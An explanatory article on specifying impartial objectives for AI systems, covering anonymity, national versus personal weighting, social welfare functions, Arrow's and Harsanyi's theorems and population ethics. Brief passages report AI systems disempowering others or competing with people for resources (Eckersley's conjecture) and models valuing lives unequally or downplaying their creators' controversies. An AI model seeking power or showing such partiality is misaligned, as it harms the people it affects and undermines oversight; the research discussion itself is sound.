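# Impartial objectives for AI systems: how they are specified and which measures of welfare and access they can use

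## What makes an AI system's objective impartial

An impartial objective for an AI system is a goal that favours no particular person, nation or political outlook among the people the system affects. Impartiality matters because organisations now let AI systems make or prepare decisions that divide benefits among many people, such as who gets a loan or a job interview. In 2025 the government of Albania said it had appointed an AI agent as its minister for public procurement, as part of a campaign against corruption. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) cites the appointment in discussing roles where people might prefer a machine to a human because impartiality is critical. An AI minister has no relatives who could profit from public contracts, but someone must still give it a standard for deciding who gets what.

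### Objective functions and whose goals they serve

An objective function is a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, which the AI system then tries to make larger. Card and Smith (2020), in *On Consequentialism and Fairness*, write the idea in one line. If $c_a$ stands for everything that follows from action $a$, and $v$ for the rule that assigns the numbers, the best action is

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a} v(c_a)$$

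When consequences are uncertain, the system takes each action, multiplies the value of each possible consequence by its probability, and adds up the results. It then picks the action with the highest sum. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, has the same structure. Roff (2020), in *Expected Utilitarianism*, points out that the design of the reward therefore determines which values the system serves.

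An objective function assigns a number to each outcome. When a system works for one person, these numbers can reflect what that person wants. When it works for many people, their wants conflict. For example, money spent on a clinic in one town cannot also pay for a road in another. Because any two numbers can be compared, the function ranks one outcome above the other or treats them as equal, even when the people concerned have never agreed on which is better.

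*Aligned with Whom* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) distinguishes two meanings of "aligned" for AI systems. Direct alignment means that a system pursues goals consistent with its operator's, whatever the effects on anyone else, while social alignment means that it pursues goals consistent with society's, counting the welfare of everybody it affects. The gap between the two consists of externalities, which are effects on people who did not agree to them and are not compensated. In one of the paper's examples, Ted builds a program to screen résumés and deletes the applicants' race from the data because he wants no racial bias. The program infers race from names and addresses and discriminates anyway, so it fails at direct alignment. Mark builds a recommendation system to maximise engagement on a social network, learns that it is increasing political polarisation, and leaves it running. His system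 does what he wants, so it is directly aligned but not socially aligned.

In Korinek and Balwit's benchmark, ideal social alignment, society operates the system and has a complete ranking of all outcomes. They think no real society can supply such a ranking, since even majority voting can produce a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Society can still supply a partial ordering, made up of the comparisons on which nearly everyone agrees, such as that saving lives is desirable. They define a socially aligned system as one that never contradicts those comparisons. This standard gives no guidance on contested cases, and Korinek and Balwit expect the set of agreed comparisons to shrink as the group grows from a club to a country to humanity.

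A socially aligned AI system is not necessarily impartial, because it can serve the agreed goals of one country's society and disregard everyone outside it. Part of the appeal of impartiality is that people who cannot agree on the best outcome might still agree that nobody's good should count for more because of who they are.

### Impartial toward whom

Before anyone can test whether an AI system's objective is impartial, they must specify in what respect and toward which group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002) adopts a definition by the philosopher Bernard Gert: someone is impartial in a certain respect, toward a certain group, if their actions in that respect are not influenced by which members of the group gain or lose. For example, a professor with five children who sits on a hiring committee can be impartial between the candidates, and between her children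 in the care she gives them, while caring far more for her own children than for anyone else's. Similarly, a health ministry's AI system could be impartial between residents while giving no weight to people across the border.

For an AI system that acts for many people, the group in Gert's definition can consist of persons, larger units such as nations, or ideologies. Each choice places a different condition on the objective.

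For persons, the standard condition is anonymity: swapping who gets what, with the amounts unchanged, leaves the score unchanged. To state it exactly, let $x_i$ be the individual metric of person $i$, the quantity that the objective records for each person, such as income or life satisfaction. A scoring rule $W$ satisfies anonymity if

$$W(x_1, \dots, x_n) = W(x_{\pi(1)}, \dots, x_{\pi(n)})$$

for every reordering $\pi$ of the $n$ people. If three people have 8, 5 and 2 units, the score must be the same as when they have 2, 8 and 5.

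Anonymity is a weaker condition than it looks. The sum of everyone's units satisfies it, as do the smallest amount anybody has and the largest. If the objective is the largest amount, the system could give everything to one person, as long as it made no difference which person. The metric can also make an objective partial. Card and Smith write the usual sum as $v(s) = \sum_e w_e(s)$, where $w_e(s)$ is the well-being of individual $e$ in state $s$, and they note that separate functions $w_e$ allow some individuals to count for more than others. For example, an objective that records two points for each euro a citizen earns and one for each euro a foreigner earns is anonymous in points but gives citizens' euros twice the weight.

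With infinitely many people, for instance an endless line of future generations, even a condition as weak as anonymity can conflict with the Pareto condition. The Pareto condition requires an outcome to score higher whenever it is better for some people and worse for nobody. *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance* (2024) recounts a result by Basu and Mitra that no objective function satisfies both conditions if well-being comes in enough different levels. This holds even if anonymity only requires the score to stay the same when finitely many people swap places.

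The matching condition for nations is that the score stays the same when two countries swap their average amounts. A weaker condition requires only that the score stay the same when the countries swap names. *Poli-Bias* (2026) applies the weaker condition to language models, the systems behind chatbots. The test gives a model the same legal facts about an armed conflict twice, reversing which country is the aggressor and which the target, and treats any difference in the substance of the legal analysis as inconsistency. An objective that adds up individual people's amounts meets the weaker condition because the sum doesn't depend on country names, but it can fail the stronger one when the countries' populations differ.

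This scheme is harder to apply to ideologies, because they hold no amounts to swap. One can instead swap the sides that requests take. If one user asks for the case for a policy and another asks for the case against it, the system should argue both sides equally well. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) states the company's aim in roughly these terms, as equal depth, engagement and quality of analysis for opposing viewpoints. An objective function would meet the corresponding condition if swapping the ideologies' rankings of outcomes left the chosen outcome unchanged. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) starts instead from how much each of two opposed groups approves of an answer, arguing that some differences in values will remain after every factual dispute is settled. It argues that the public needs some AI systems that people on all sides trust, not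 that every system should be neutral. This is a narrower claim than the ones liberal philosophers have made about the neutrality of the state.

### Two countries, two projects

These conditions can conflict. Suppose country A has 90 people, country B has 10, and an AI system can carry out one of two projects.

| | Each person in A | Each person in B | Total over persons | Sum of the two national averages |
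|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project 1 | 1 | 0 | 90 | 1 |
| Project 2 | 0 | 5 | 50 | 5 |

Suppose country A has 90 residents and country B has 10. Project 1 gives each resident of A one unit of benefit, and project 2 gives each resident of B five. If every person counts equally, project 1 is better because it provides 90 units in total, compared with 50 for project 2. If the two national averages count equally, project 2 is better because it raises B's average by five units, while project 1 raises A's by only one. Giving one person a unit raises the average by a ninetieth in A and a tenth in B, so using national averages gives each resident of B nine times the weight of a resident of A. The two methods rank the projects differently whenever project 2 gives each resident of B more than one unit but fewer than nine.

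Anonymity and impartiality between nations conflict even for objectives that don't add up people's units. In one outcome, each of the 90 people in A has 1 unit and each of the ten people in B has 5. Impartiality between nations requires the same score when the averages are swapped, so that everyone in A has 5 and everyone in B has 1. Anonymity requires the score to stay the same however those amounts are reassigned among the 100 people. One reassignment gives 5 units to all ten people in B and to 80 people in A, and leaves ten people in A with 1. The two conditions therefore give this outcome the same score as the first, even though 80 people are better off and nobody is worse off. An objective that rewards such an improvement has to give up one of the conditions.

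Milanovic (2013), in *Global Income Inequality in Numbers*, compares inequality between countries when each country counts once, as in the UN General Assembly, with inequality when each counts by its population. From about 1980 to 2000, the unweighted measure rose because rich countries on average grew faster than poor ones, while the weighted measure fell, mainly because China grew so quickly. An AI system with the goal of reducing inequality between countries would have scored those two decades as a failure on the unweighted measure and a success on the weighted one, and its designers might have regarded the choice of weighting as a technical detail.

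The usual argument for counting persons is cosmopolitanism, which Cabrera (2008) describes as the view that individuals, rather than societies or states, are the ultimate units of moral concern. But Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, observes that "one individual, one vote" can let a majority override a minority, and that the United States gave every state two senators to protect the small ones. The same worry applies here. If the choice between the projects is repeated ten times, a plain sum over persons gives everything to A every time. This seems wrong because ten people end up with nothing, and an objective can address that by giving extra weight to those who have less, without mentioning borders.

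Impartiality between persons also conflicts with neutrality between ideologies. Many people believe that a government owes more to its own citizens than to foreigners, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people commonly regard loyalty to one's country as a virtue. If B's government counted its own residents double, project 2 would win by 100 to 90. Giving everyone a weight of one therefore favors the cosmopolitan position in this dispute.

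### The working parts of an objective

Baum divides the design of any system that follows society's values into three decisions: standing (whose values count), measurement and aggregation. For an objective function, it helps to split these into five parts. The plain sum over persons favours project 1, but changing any of the five parts can reverse that result.

1. Who counts. If project 2 would also bring five units each to ten people not yet born in B, and the objective includes them, it wins by 100 to 90. Baum's own case is a self-driving car that learns how fast to drive from its occupants, which leaves out everybody else who has to live with the pollution.
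2. What the objective measures for each person. If the units are income, project 1 wins. If project 2 pays for medical treatment and the metric is years of healthy life, it may well lose.
3. The common scale. Adding up needs interpersonal comparisons, judgements that one person gains more than another. If a unit does twice as much for someone in B as for someone in A, project 2 wins by 100 to 90.
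4. The rule for adding up, which economists call a social welfare function. Suppose people in A start with 10 units and people in B with 2. A rule that looks only at the worst-off person then prefers project 2, which lifts that person from 2 to 7.
5. The treatment of disagreement about values. Some residents may reject the metric itself. The designers could take a vote, restrict the system to comparisons that nearly everyone accepts, or look for principles that people could endorse under a fair procedure, as the philosopher Iason Gabriel proposes.

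Baum argues that designers cannot "let the AI figure it out" by having it learn what people want, because these decisions concern how it would learn that. The answers also depend heavily on how people are asked. He cites a review of 41 studies of how people value the future, in which the discount rates ran from −6% (later gains count for more) to infinity (later gains count for nothing), and attributes much of the spread to differences in procedure. *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* (Baum and Slavkovik, 2025) extends the point to systems that developers train on human feedback, where pooling people's preferences moves the moral judgements to another part of the process, often one where they are hard to see. Baum accepts that consulting people can reduce how much designers impose their own views, but not eliminate it.

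### Written objectives and the values that models show

Chatbot developers publish documents describing how their models should behave, but few publish anything like a formula for the good of society. In its constitution for the Claude models, Anthropic asks for a good and wise agent that uses judgement in the face of moral disagreement. In its Model Spec, OpenAI forbids its assistant to steer users in pursuit of an agenda of its own. These texts are objectives in a loose sense, and the values that a trained model shows in its answers can depart from them. *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) opens by quoting several companies' statements about fairness and neutrality, and finds that some AI systems play down their own creators' controversies.

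Researchers can estimate the values a model shows by giving it choices. *Utility Engineering* (2025) describes a method that fits a utility curve to a model's choices between different quantities of various goods, then uses it to calculate exchange rates, such as how many lives in one country the model treats as equal to one life in another. An objective that counts lives anonymously would set every exchange rate between lives at one to one. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, valued lives in the United States well below lives in China, and lives in China below lives in Pakistan.

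It is unclear whether figures like these amount to an objective. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models choose between pairs of options, over 1.2 million decisions, while writing news articles, Reddit posts, school essays or video scripts. The broad order of preferences across different kinds of outcome stayed stable across these tasks, but the exchange rates shifted by a median factor of 2.47. A rate of one to one in a news article is therefore weak evidence about the same model's rate in a school essay.

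A written document, unlike an objective function, can leave a conflict between two outcomes unresolved, and the model will still give some answer when a user asks. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) describes more than 300,000 scenarios that force a choice between two values from a list of 3,307. It links the scenarios on which models disagree most to problems in the text of OpenAI's specification.

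## Adding up benefits to different people

Suppose an AI system can bring about one of three outcomes for three people: (12, 12, 1), (9, 7, 4) or (5, 5, 5). Each number is one person's amount, in units that everyone accepts as comparable. A social welfare function turns each list into one score. Anonymity requires only that the score not depend on which person has which amount, so economists add further conditions.

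### Conditions on the score

The Pareto condition requires the score to rise whenever some people gain at nobody's expense. A weaker version requires this only when everybody gains. Sakamoto (2025), in *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings*, calls the two strong and weak Pareto. Even weak Pareto excludes some formulas that look sensible. *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (2025) gives average utility minus $\lambda$ times the variance as an example of an egalitarian formula. With $\lambda = 1$, the outcome (5, 5, 5) scores 5. Raising everyone to (6, 6, 12) lifts the average to 8 but also lifts the variance from 0 to 8, so the score falls to 0 and an AI system with this objective would reject a change that benefits all three people.

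Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires the ranking of two outcomes to depend only on how people fare in those two. Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024), in *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?*, impose it on an AI policymaker so that adding or removing a third option cannot reverse a decision. Any score computed from an outcome's own amounts meets it. (Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem uses the same condition, but for rules that know only how each person ranks the outcomes.)

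Separability, a different kind of independence, requires that if a person has the same amount in two outcomes, the ranking of those outcomes does not depend on that amount. Endriss (2010) points out in *Lecture Notes on Fair Division* that this is more demanding than it sounds, because it stops a rule from comparing the people a decision affects with everyone else.

Under the Pigou-Dalton principle, moving units from a better-off person to a worse-off one must not lower the score, as long as the total stays the same and their positions aren't reversed. For example, (4, 4) must score at least as high as (2, 6).

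### The formulas

The simplest rules are the sum, the Nash product (after the mathematician John Nash) and the minimum:

$$W_{\text{sum}} = \sum_i x_i \qquad W_{\text{Nash}} = \prod_i x_i \qquad W_{\min} = \min_i x_i$$

| | (12, 12, 1) | (9, 7, 4) | (5, 5, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | **25** | 20 | 15 |
| Nash product | 144 | **252** | 125 |
| Minimum | 1 | 4 | **5** |

Each rule selects a different outcome. The product is highest for (9, 7, 4) because it responds to proportional changes. Raising one person from 1 unit to 4 multiplies the product by four, which outweighs cutting the other two from 12 to 9 and from 12 to 7.

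The minimum violates strong Pareto, because it scores (5, 5, 5) and (5, 9, 9) the same, and it isn't separable. Leximin fixes both faults by comparing the worst-off people in two outcomes first, then the second worst-off if those are level, and so on. But Endriss notes that no formula giving each outcome a single number reproduces the leximin ranking, so leximin is not strictly an objective function. A system that needs a number can approximate it by sorting the amounts from lowest to highest and weighting them 1, $\alpha$, $\alpha^2$ and so on, with a small $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, (5, 5, 5) scores 5.55, (9, 7, 4) scores 4.79 and (12, 12, 1) scores 2.32.

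A concave sum covers the ground between these rules. It adds up a transformed version of each person's amount, in which further units count for less and less:

$$W_\varepsilon = \sum_i \frac{x_i^{1-\varepsilon}}{1-\varepsilon} \quad (\varepsilon \neq 1), \qquad W_1 = \sum_i \ln x_i$$

The parameter $\varepsilon$ is the inequality aversion. A small gain to someone who has $x$ units counts in proportion to $x^{-\varepsilon}$. At $\varepsilon = 0$ the formula is the plain sum, at $\varepsilon = 1$ it ranks outcomes as the Nash product does, and as $\varepsilon$ grows it approaches absolute priority for the worst off. In the example, (12, 12, 1) ranks highest when $\varepsilon$ is below about two thirds, (9, 7, 4) from there up to about 5.5, and (5, 5, 5) above that. At 5.5, a small gain to someone with 4 units counts more than eighty times as much as the same gain to someone with 9.

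The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice* explains that such a score can be read as the equal amount per person that would score the same. At $\varepsilon = 2$, (12, 12, 1) scores the same as 2.57 units each, so equal shares would score at least as high even if achieving them lost up to 69% of the total. The entry also links the concave sum to Derek Parfit's priority view, on which people's claims are stronger because they are badly off, not because others have more. An egalitarian who objects to the gap itself needs a rule that isn't separable.

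Anonymity therefore doesn't settle the dispute between utilitarians and egalitarians, and neither do the other conditions. With positive amounts, the sum, the Nash product and leximin all satisfy anonymity, strong Pareto, independence of irrelevant alternatives, separability and Pigou-Dalton, yet each ranks a different outcome highest. Strong Pareto doesn't rank the three outcomes because each is worse for somebody than either of the others. Pigou-Dalton doesn't rank them either, because moving from (12, 12, 1) to (9, 7, 4) reduces inequality but also destroys five units.

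Berdoz and Wattenhofer define an AI policymaker as aligned if it always maximises expected future social welfare, but they leave the inequality-aversion parameter open, so two systems could both be aligned in their sense and govern very differently. The parameter also affects how much a system can learn by polling a random sample of residents. If social welfare is the sum of individual welfare, the chance of a large error falls quickly as the sample grows. If it is the welfare of the worst-off person, the guarantee depends on the sample including that person, and a poll of 1,000 people out of a million has only a 0.1% chance of doing so.

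### Many small gains against one large loss

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon imagines Jones, who is trapped in a television station's transmitter room and receiving painful electric shocks. Freeing him at once would interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. If welfare is summed across people, the mild annoyance of enough viewers outweighs his pain. Under leximin, no number of annoyed viewers can outweigh it, but leximin would also require huge losses for millions of better-off people to give the worst-off person a tiny gain.

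Many people want to avoid both results, but Sakamoto proves that the obvious compromise is inconsistent. It combines two principles. The first is that a large gain for one badly-off person outweighs small losses for any number of well-off people. The second is that large gains for some fixed number of people outweigh a small loss for one. Suppose there are 6 poor people and 108 rich ones. The first principle lets society raise one poor person by 10 units while every rich person loses 1. Doing this for all six poor people takes 6 units from each rich person. The second principle lets society take 2 units from a poor person to give three rich people 5 each. If this is done six times to each poor person, with three different rich people benefiting each time, every rich person benefits once. Each poor person has then gained 10 and lost 12, and each rich person has lost 6 and gained 5, so everyone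 is worse off even though each step was acceptable under one of the principles.

Sakamoto avoids the problem by replacing the fixed number of winners with a fixed share of the population. The drawback is that the same trade-off can be judged differently in a small town and a large country.

### When AI agents follow different rules

Developers who disagree about these rules may build systems that cannot work together. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a game in which two agents each choose between two actions. If both choose B, they receive 4 and 1. If both choose S, they receive 2 each. If their choices differ, they get nothing. The sum is highest when both choose B, and the minimum is highest when both choose S. The Nash product is highest when they toss a shared coin to decide between these two outcomes,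 which gives expected payoffs of 3 and 1.5. An agent that maximises the sum and one that maximises the minimum will choose different actions and get nothing, the worst outcome under both rules.

The problem arises because the game is asymmetric. If the payoffs were (3, 2) and (2, 3), the coin toss would be acceptable under every impartial rule. Impartiality also rules out some demands, such as a demand for (1, 11) over (15, 10).

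The researchers trained agents separately and then paired them, in a repeated version of this game and in a grid world where agents collect coins. In comparison games with a single cooperative outcome, the paired agents usually cooperated. In the asymmetric games, performance fell slightly when both agents followed the same welfare function and sharply when they followed different ones. In the grid world, agents sometimes mistook a partner's pursuit of a different impartial welfare function for cheating and punished it.

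To reduce coordination failures, Stastny and colleagues gave agents a set of acceptable welfare functions and let them switch when a partner seemed to be using a different one. In the repeated game, coordination then failed only when the two agents' sets had nothing in common. But this flexibility can be exploited. An agent that accepts either the sum of rewards or an inequality-averse function will use the inequality-averse one whenever its partner accepts nothing else, which gives developers a reason to build agents that refuse to switch. The games were small, the agents knew each other's rewards, and the researchers wrote the list of welfare functions by hand, so the size of the effect in other settings is uncertain.

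*Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (Chaki, Gourru and Velcin, 2026) offers less direct evidence, from 600 debates in which pairs of language-model agents negotiated over intensive-care places, drugs and nursing hours for eight patients. One agent drew on texts about an ethical framework, while its partner either had no framework or was instructed to discriminate. Agents given utilitarian texts scored lower on expected survival, the study's utilitarian measure, than agents given prioritarian texts, which favour the disadvantaged (5.17 against 5.54). So an agent may not pursue the rule its developers chose, which would make disagreements between agents harder to predict. The models, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, date from 2024, and no debate paired two reasonable frameworks.

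*From Chats to Markets* (2026) tested newer models as buyers and sellers in 160 tasks. They reached agreement easily, but a Claude model struck deals that were both efficient and evenly split in only 8.5% of cases, and GPT-5.4 in 8.1%. Each agent bargained for its own side, so these failures reflect poor bargaining as much as any clash of principles. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) proposes that agents express their commitments to each other in terms of shared values, but leaves open how to check that an agent is sincere.

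### Who is in the sum

All these formulas start from a fixed list of individuals. Card and Smith observe that common fairness criteria in machine learning count only a lending system's effects on applicants, not on their families, their neighbours or anyone a financial crisis would hurt.

Animals are harder to include because their welfare also needs a weight relative to people's. Suppose the outcome (12, 12, 1) depends on a farm that leaves 100 hens a tenth of a unit worse off each, while the other outcomes don't affect hens. If a hen's unit counts as much as a person's, the total falls from 25 to 15 and (9, 7, 4) ranks first. If it counts less than half as much, (12, 12, 1) still ranks first. Anonymity among people doesn't determine that weight. An objective that covers all sentient beings would also have to include AI systems if any of them were sentient.

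Impartial objectives usually give less weight to the welfare of future people. Berdoz and Wattenhofer's formula shrinks welfare by a constant factor in each later period. With a factor of 0.97 a year, a unit enjoyed a century from now counts about a twentieth as much as one today, so the objective isn't anonymous between generations. Card and Smith mention the argument that distance in time should matter no more than distance in space. They add that the far future is hard to predict. This makes it uncertain what will help future people, but it doesn't justify counting them for less.

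Removing the discount brings back the conflict between anonymity and Pareto for an infinite sequence of generations. With strong Pareto, no objective function exists even if well-being has only two possible levels, according to *On social welfare orders satisfying anonymity and asymptotic density-one Pareto* (2020). Weak Pareto is easier to satisfy. If the possible levels are 1, 2, 3, ..., the lowest level of any generation can serve as the score. For a variant of weak Pareto, *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto* (Dubey and Laguzzi, 2026) proves that a function exists only if the possible levels contain no sequence that, like the integers, is endless in both directions. Well-being therefore can't be allowed to take every value between 0 and 1.

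### Choices that change who exists

Some decisions change how many people there will be. In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley (2019) argues that AI systems can face such decisions without anyone intending it. His examples include software that allocates doctors' time and laboratory tests, and so trades off the life span, quality of life and fertility of many people. He applies theorems by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, which show that no ranking of populations can satisfy several strong intuitions at once.

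The simplest theorem has four steps. It starts with a million people at welfare level 100, where 0 is a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it.

1. Raise the million to 101 and add a much larger group at level 1. Everyone already there gains and the new lives are worth living, so the result is not worse.
2. Put everyone at level 2. If the added group is large enough, this is at least as good, because it ends the inequality.
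3. Raise everyone to 3. This is better.
4. A million excellent lives are at least as good as any number of lives at level 3, which are barely worth living.

Together the steps imply that the original population is better than itself, so every objective function must conflict with at least one step. The sum conflicts with step 4, because 34 million people at level 3 have a higher total than a million at 100. Philosophers call this ranking the Repugnant Conclusion. The average conflicts with step 1, because adding 50 million people at level 1 lowers the average from 100 to about 3, although every existing person has gained.

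Eckersley considers four replies before giving his own.

- The stakes are low for today's systems. He answers that small decisions already involve the same tensions, and that people often trust decision software too readily.
- A system could learn its objective from human feedback. But if what it learns is a complete ranking, the theorems apply to that ranking too.
- Designers could set an exchange rate between total and average welfare. A rate that seems right for today's population would let the total swamp the average in a much larger one.
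- Designers could accept one unwelcome conclusion, as the philosopher Michael Huemer does with the Repugnant Conclusion. Eckersley thinks it irresponsible to build one into a powerful system while people disagree so deeply.

He proposes making the objective uncertain. In one version, the system can treat two outcomes as incomparable, and he proves that it must then leave at least two of the steps undecided. If it accepted steps 1 to 3, it would have to rank everyone at level 3 above the original million, which contradicts step 4 instead of leaving it undecided. In the other version, the system gives each comparison a probability. Every possible ranking violates at least one of the four steps, so the four probabilities of violation must add up to at least 100%, and at least one of them must be 25% or more. For a cycle of $n$ steps, at least one must be $1/n$ or more.

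Uncertainty removes the contradiction but doesn't determine what the system should do. Eckersley suggests that it act when one option is more likely to be best by a set margin, and otherwise ask a human. He concedes that none of the available ways to handle ties is ideal. Doing nothing favours the status quo, and asking a human passes the dilemma to someone whose intuitions produce the same cycle. A similar cycle can arise even when a decision creates no one, as in Sakamoto's case of 114 people.

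Eckersley also conjectures that powerful agents whose objectives are certain and open-ended will almost always try to disempower others, and that agents with uncertain objectives will not, unless the others threaten a wide range of goals. He proves neither claim, and his advice gives a reason to doubt the second. He suggests that a very capable agent facing a tie could do research to break it. Research takes resources, so an agent with uncertain objectives might also compete with people for them.

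## Putting different people's preferences on one scale

The formulas for adding up benefits assume that a unit of benefit means the same for everyone. This assumption is hard to defend when benefit is measured by how far an outcome satisfies someone's preferences. Suppose an AI system must choose one of three options for Ann and Ben, who rate them as follows.

| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 10 | 6 | 0 |
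| Ben | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Sum | **10** | 7 | 2 |
| Sum with Ben's ratings multiplied by 100 | 10 | 106 | **200** |
| Sum with each person's ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1 | 1 | **1.1** | 1 |

Each way of adding selects a different option, although neither person's preferences have changed.

### What a utility function records

Economists usually derive such ratings from choices between lotteries. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if someone's choices meet a few consistency conditions, we can assign each outcome a number, called its utility, so that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Ann's 6 for y means she is indifferent between y and a lottery with a 60% chance of x and a 40% chance of z.

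Ratings of 110, 70 and 10 would describe the same choices. Someone's utilities can be multiplied by any positive number and shifted by any constant without changing the preferences they represent (Pitis, 2023, *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*). Shifting Ben's ratings adds the same amount to every option's total, so the ranking of the options stays the same. Multiplying them can change the ranking, and Ben's choices give no reason to prefer one multiplier over another.

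Utility scales, like temperature scales, have arbitrary zeros and units. Anyone can match two thermometers by putting both in boiling water, but Luce and Raiffa wrote in 1957 that preferences seem to lack any such "outside thing" (quoted in Caradonna and Raines, *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, 2026). Kenneth Arrow made a similar complaint: "I have no objection to adding them up if there's something to add."

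### Arrow's theorem

One response is to use only each person's ranking of the options. Arrow proved that, with at least three options, any rule that turns every possible set of individual rankings into a complete and consistent social ranking, and satisfies weak Pareto and independence of irrelevant alternatives, must let one person's preferences always decide the result.

A simplified case shows where the conflict comes from. Ann prefers x to y and Ben prefers y to x, so a rule that treats people alike and options alike must rank x and y as tied. A third option, z, is a slightly worse version of x, and both people rank it just below x. Ann still prefers z to y and Ben still prefers y to z, so z also ties with y. Since x and z both tie with y, they must tie with each other, although both people prefer x to z.

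Utilities contain more information than rankings, but the extra information doesn't help without comparisons between people. Under independence, a rule comparing x and y can use only Ann's 10 and 6 and Ben's 0 and 1. Rescaling can turn Ann's numbers into 1 and 0 or into 1,000 and 0, so the only usable information is which option each person prefers. *Welfarist Control Design* (Hall, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a guide for engineers who automate the sharing of resources such as power and road space, sets out which rules become available as designers accept more comparisons. The table assumes anonymity.

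| What the designer can compare between people | Rule that remains |
|---|---|
| Nothing, but there is a fixed fallback outcome | Product of gains over the fallback |
| Who is worse off, but not by how much | Welfare of the worst-off person |
| The size of gains and losses, but not levels | Sum |
| Both levels and differences | Average, adjusted for inequality |

(The second row also needs a condition that favours transfers to worse-off people.) In one simulation, a server divides transmission power among three people watching videos, with frames per second standing in for welfare. Maximising the sum gives the power to whoever can use it most efficiently and leaves the others with too little. Maximising the product gives everyone equal power as long as nobody's video has reached full speed. The worst-off rule equalises frame rates as far as possible, however much efficiency is lost.

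### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 John Harsanyi found a way to derive a sum. He escaped Arrow's result, as Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey (2024) note in *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis*, by assuming expected-utility preferences and dropping independence of irrelevant alternatives. His theorem assumes that each person's preferences meet the von Neumann-Morgenstern conditions, that society's preferences do too, and that society is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every person is. Society's utility must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities, plus a constant:

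$$U(x) = c + \sum_i w_i U_i(x)$$

The proof is easy to follow for Ann and Ben. Whatever utilities society assigns to x, y and z, some choice of the three numbers $c$, $w_{\text{Ann}}$ and $w_{\text{Ben}}$ reproduces them. Suppose there is also an option d that Ann rates 4 and Ben rates 1. An equal chance of x or z gives Ann an expected utility of 5 and Ben an expected utility of 1, and so does an equal chance of y or d. Both people are indifferent between these lotteries, so society must be too, which means that $U(d) = U(x) + U(z) - U(y)$. The weighted sum gives d the same value. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024) extends this step to any finite number of people and options.

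The theorem doesn't determine the weights. If society's preferences must also satisfy strong Pareto, the weights must be positive but can be any size. With Ann's weight set at 1, the sum selects x if Ben's weight is below 4, y if it is between 4 and 6, and z if it is above 6. Harsanyi argued separately for equal weights by considering a choice made without knowing which person one will be, but equal weights still need a common scale. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) uses the theorem to justify training language models on the sum of users' utilities. It also requires society to treat users symmetrically, but symmetry fixes the weights only once someone has chosen the units.

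Harsanyi's theorem also assumes that everyone uses the same probabilities. Suppose Ann bets Ben that it will rain, and the winner gains 10 units of utility while the loser loses 10. Ann thinks the chance of rain is 80% and Ben thinks it is 20%, so each expects to gain 6 and both want the bet. But the gain and loss always cancel, so the bet adds nothing to the total for an AI system that weights their utilities equally. Pitis suggests applying the system's own probabilities to everyone's utilities. This makes sense if the system is better informed, but it means acting on the preferences people would have if they shared the system's beliefs.

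Preferences are also hard to combine when people discount the future at different rates. In Pitis's example, an agent adds up two objectives, play and work. A day of play is worth 0.5, and each later day counts half as much as the one before. A day of work is worth 0.3, and each later day counts 90% as much as the one before. Playing today and working from tomorrow scores 3.2, while working from the start scores 3, so the agent plays. It faces the same choice every day, so it plays forever, which scores only 1. Pitis proves that Harsanyi's conditions conflict with consistency over time when people's discount rates can differ. His solution makes the reward for an action depend on what the agent has done before.

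### Scaling from 0 to 1

Each common fix amounts to choosing a weight for Ben's ratings. Relative utilitarianism sets each person's worst option at 0 and best option at 1, then adds the rescaled ratings for each option. Ann's ratings become 1, 0.6 and 0, and Ben's become 0, 0.5 and 1. A point on Ben's original scale now counts five times as much as a point on Ann's, and y has the highest total.

The moral judgement is that everyone has an equal stake in the available options, so moving a person from their worst option to their best counts the same for everyone. This is a natural assumption about voters, but it is much less attractive if the choice determines whether Ann gets an operation and what colour Ben's ward is painted.

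Peitler and Schlag derive the equal stakes from symmetry. Option x is best for Ann and worst for Ben, and z is the reverse. A planner who treats people alike and options alike must be indifferent between x and z, so Ann's 10 for x must equal Ben's 2 for z multiplied by his weight, which is therefore 5.

If a new option q is added, which Ann rates 0 and Ben rates 10, Ben's scaled ratings for x, y and z become 0, 0.1 and 0.2. The total for y falls from 1.1 to 0.7, below the totals for x and q, which are 1 each. So y now ranks below x, although neither Ann nor Ben has changed their mind about x or y. Hall and colleagues think this allows manipulation, because anyone who can add or alter an option can change how the others rank.

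Peitler and Schlag accept some dependence on other options and prove two theorems about it. Both theorems assume that society has expected-utility preferences and that strong Pareto and anonymity hold.

- If preferences about options outside the current menu may not matter, but the menu itself may, society must scale each person's utilities over the menu. In the example, y wins until q joins the menu.
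- If the menu may not matter, but preferences about other possible options may, society must scale over everything that could be on a menu. If q is possible but unavailable today, x wins.

Each theorem relaxes one condition, but the weaker version still prevents options within everybody's existing range from affecting the result. Adding q changes the result because it extends Ben's range.

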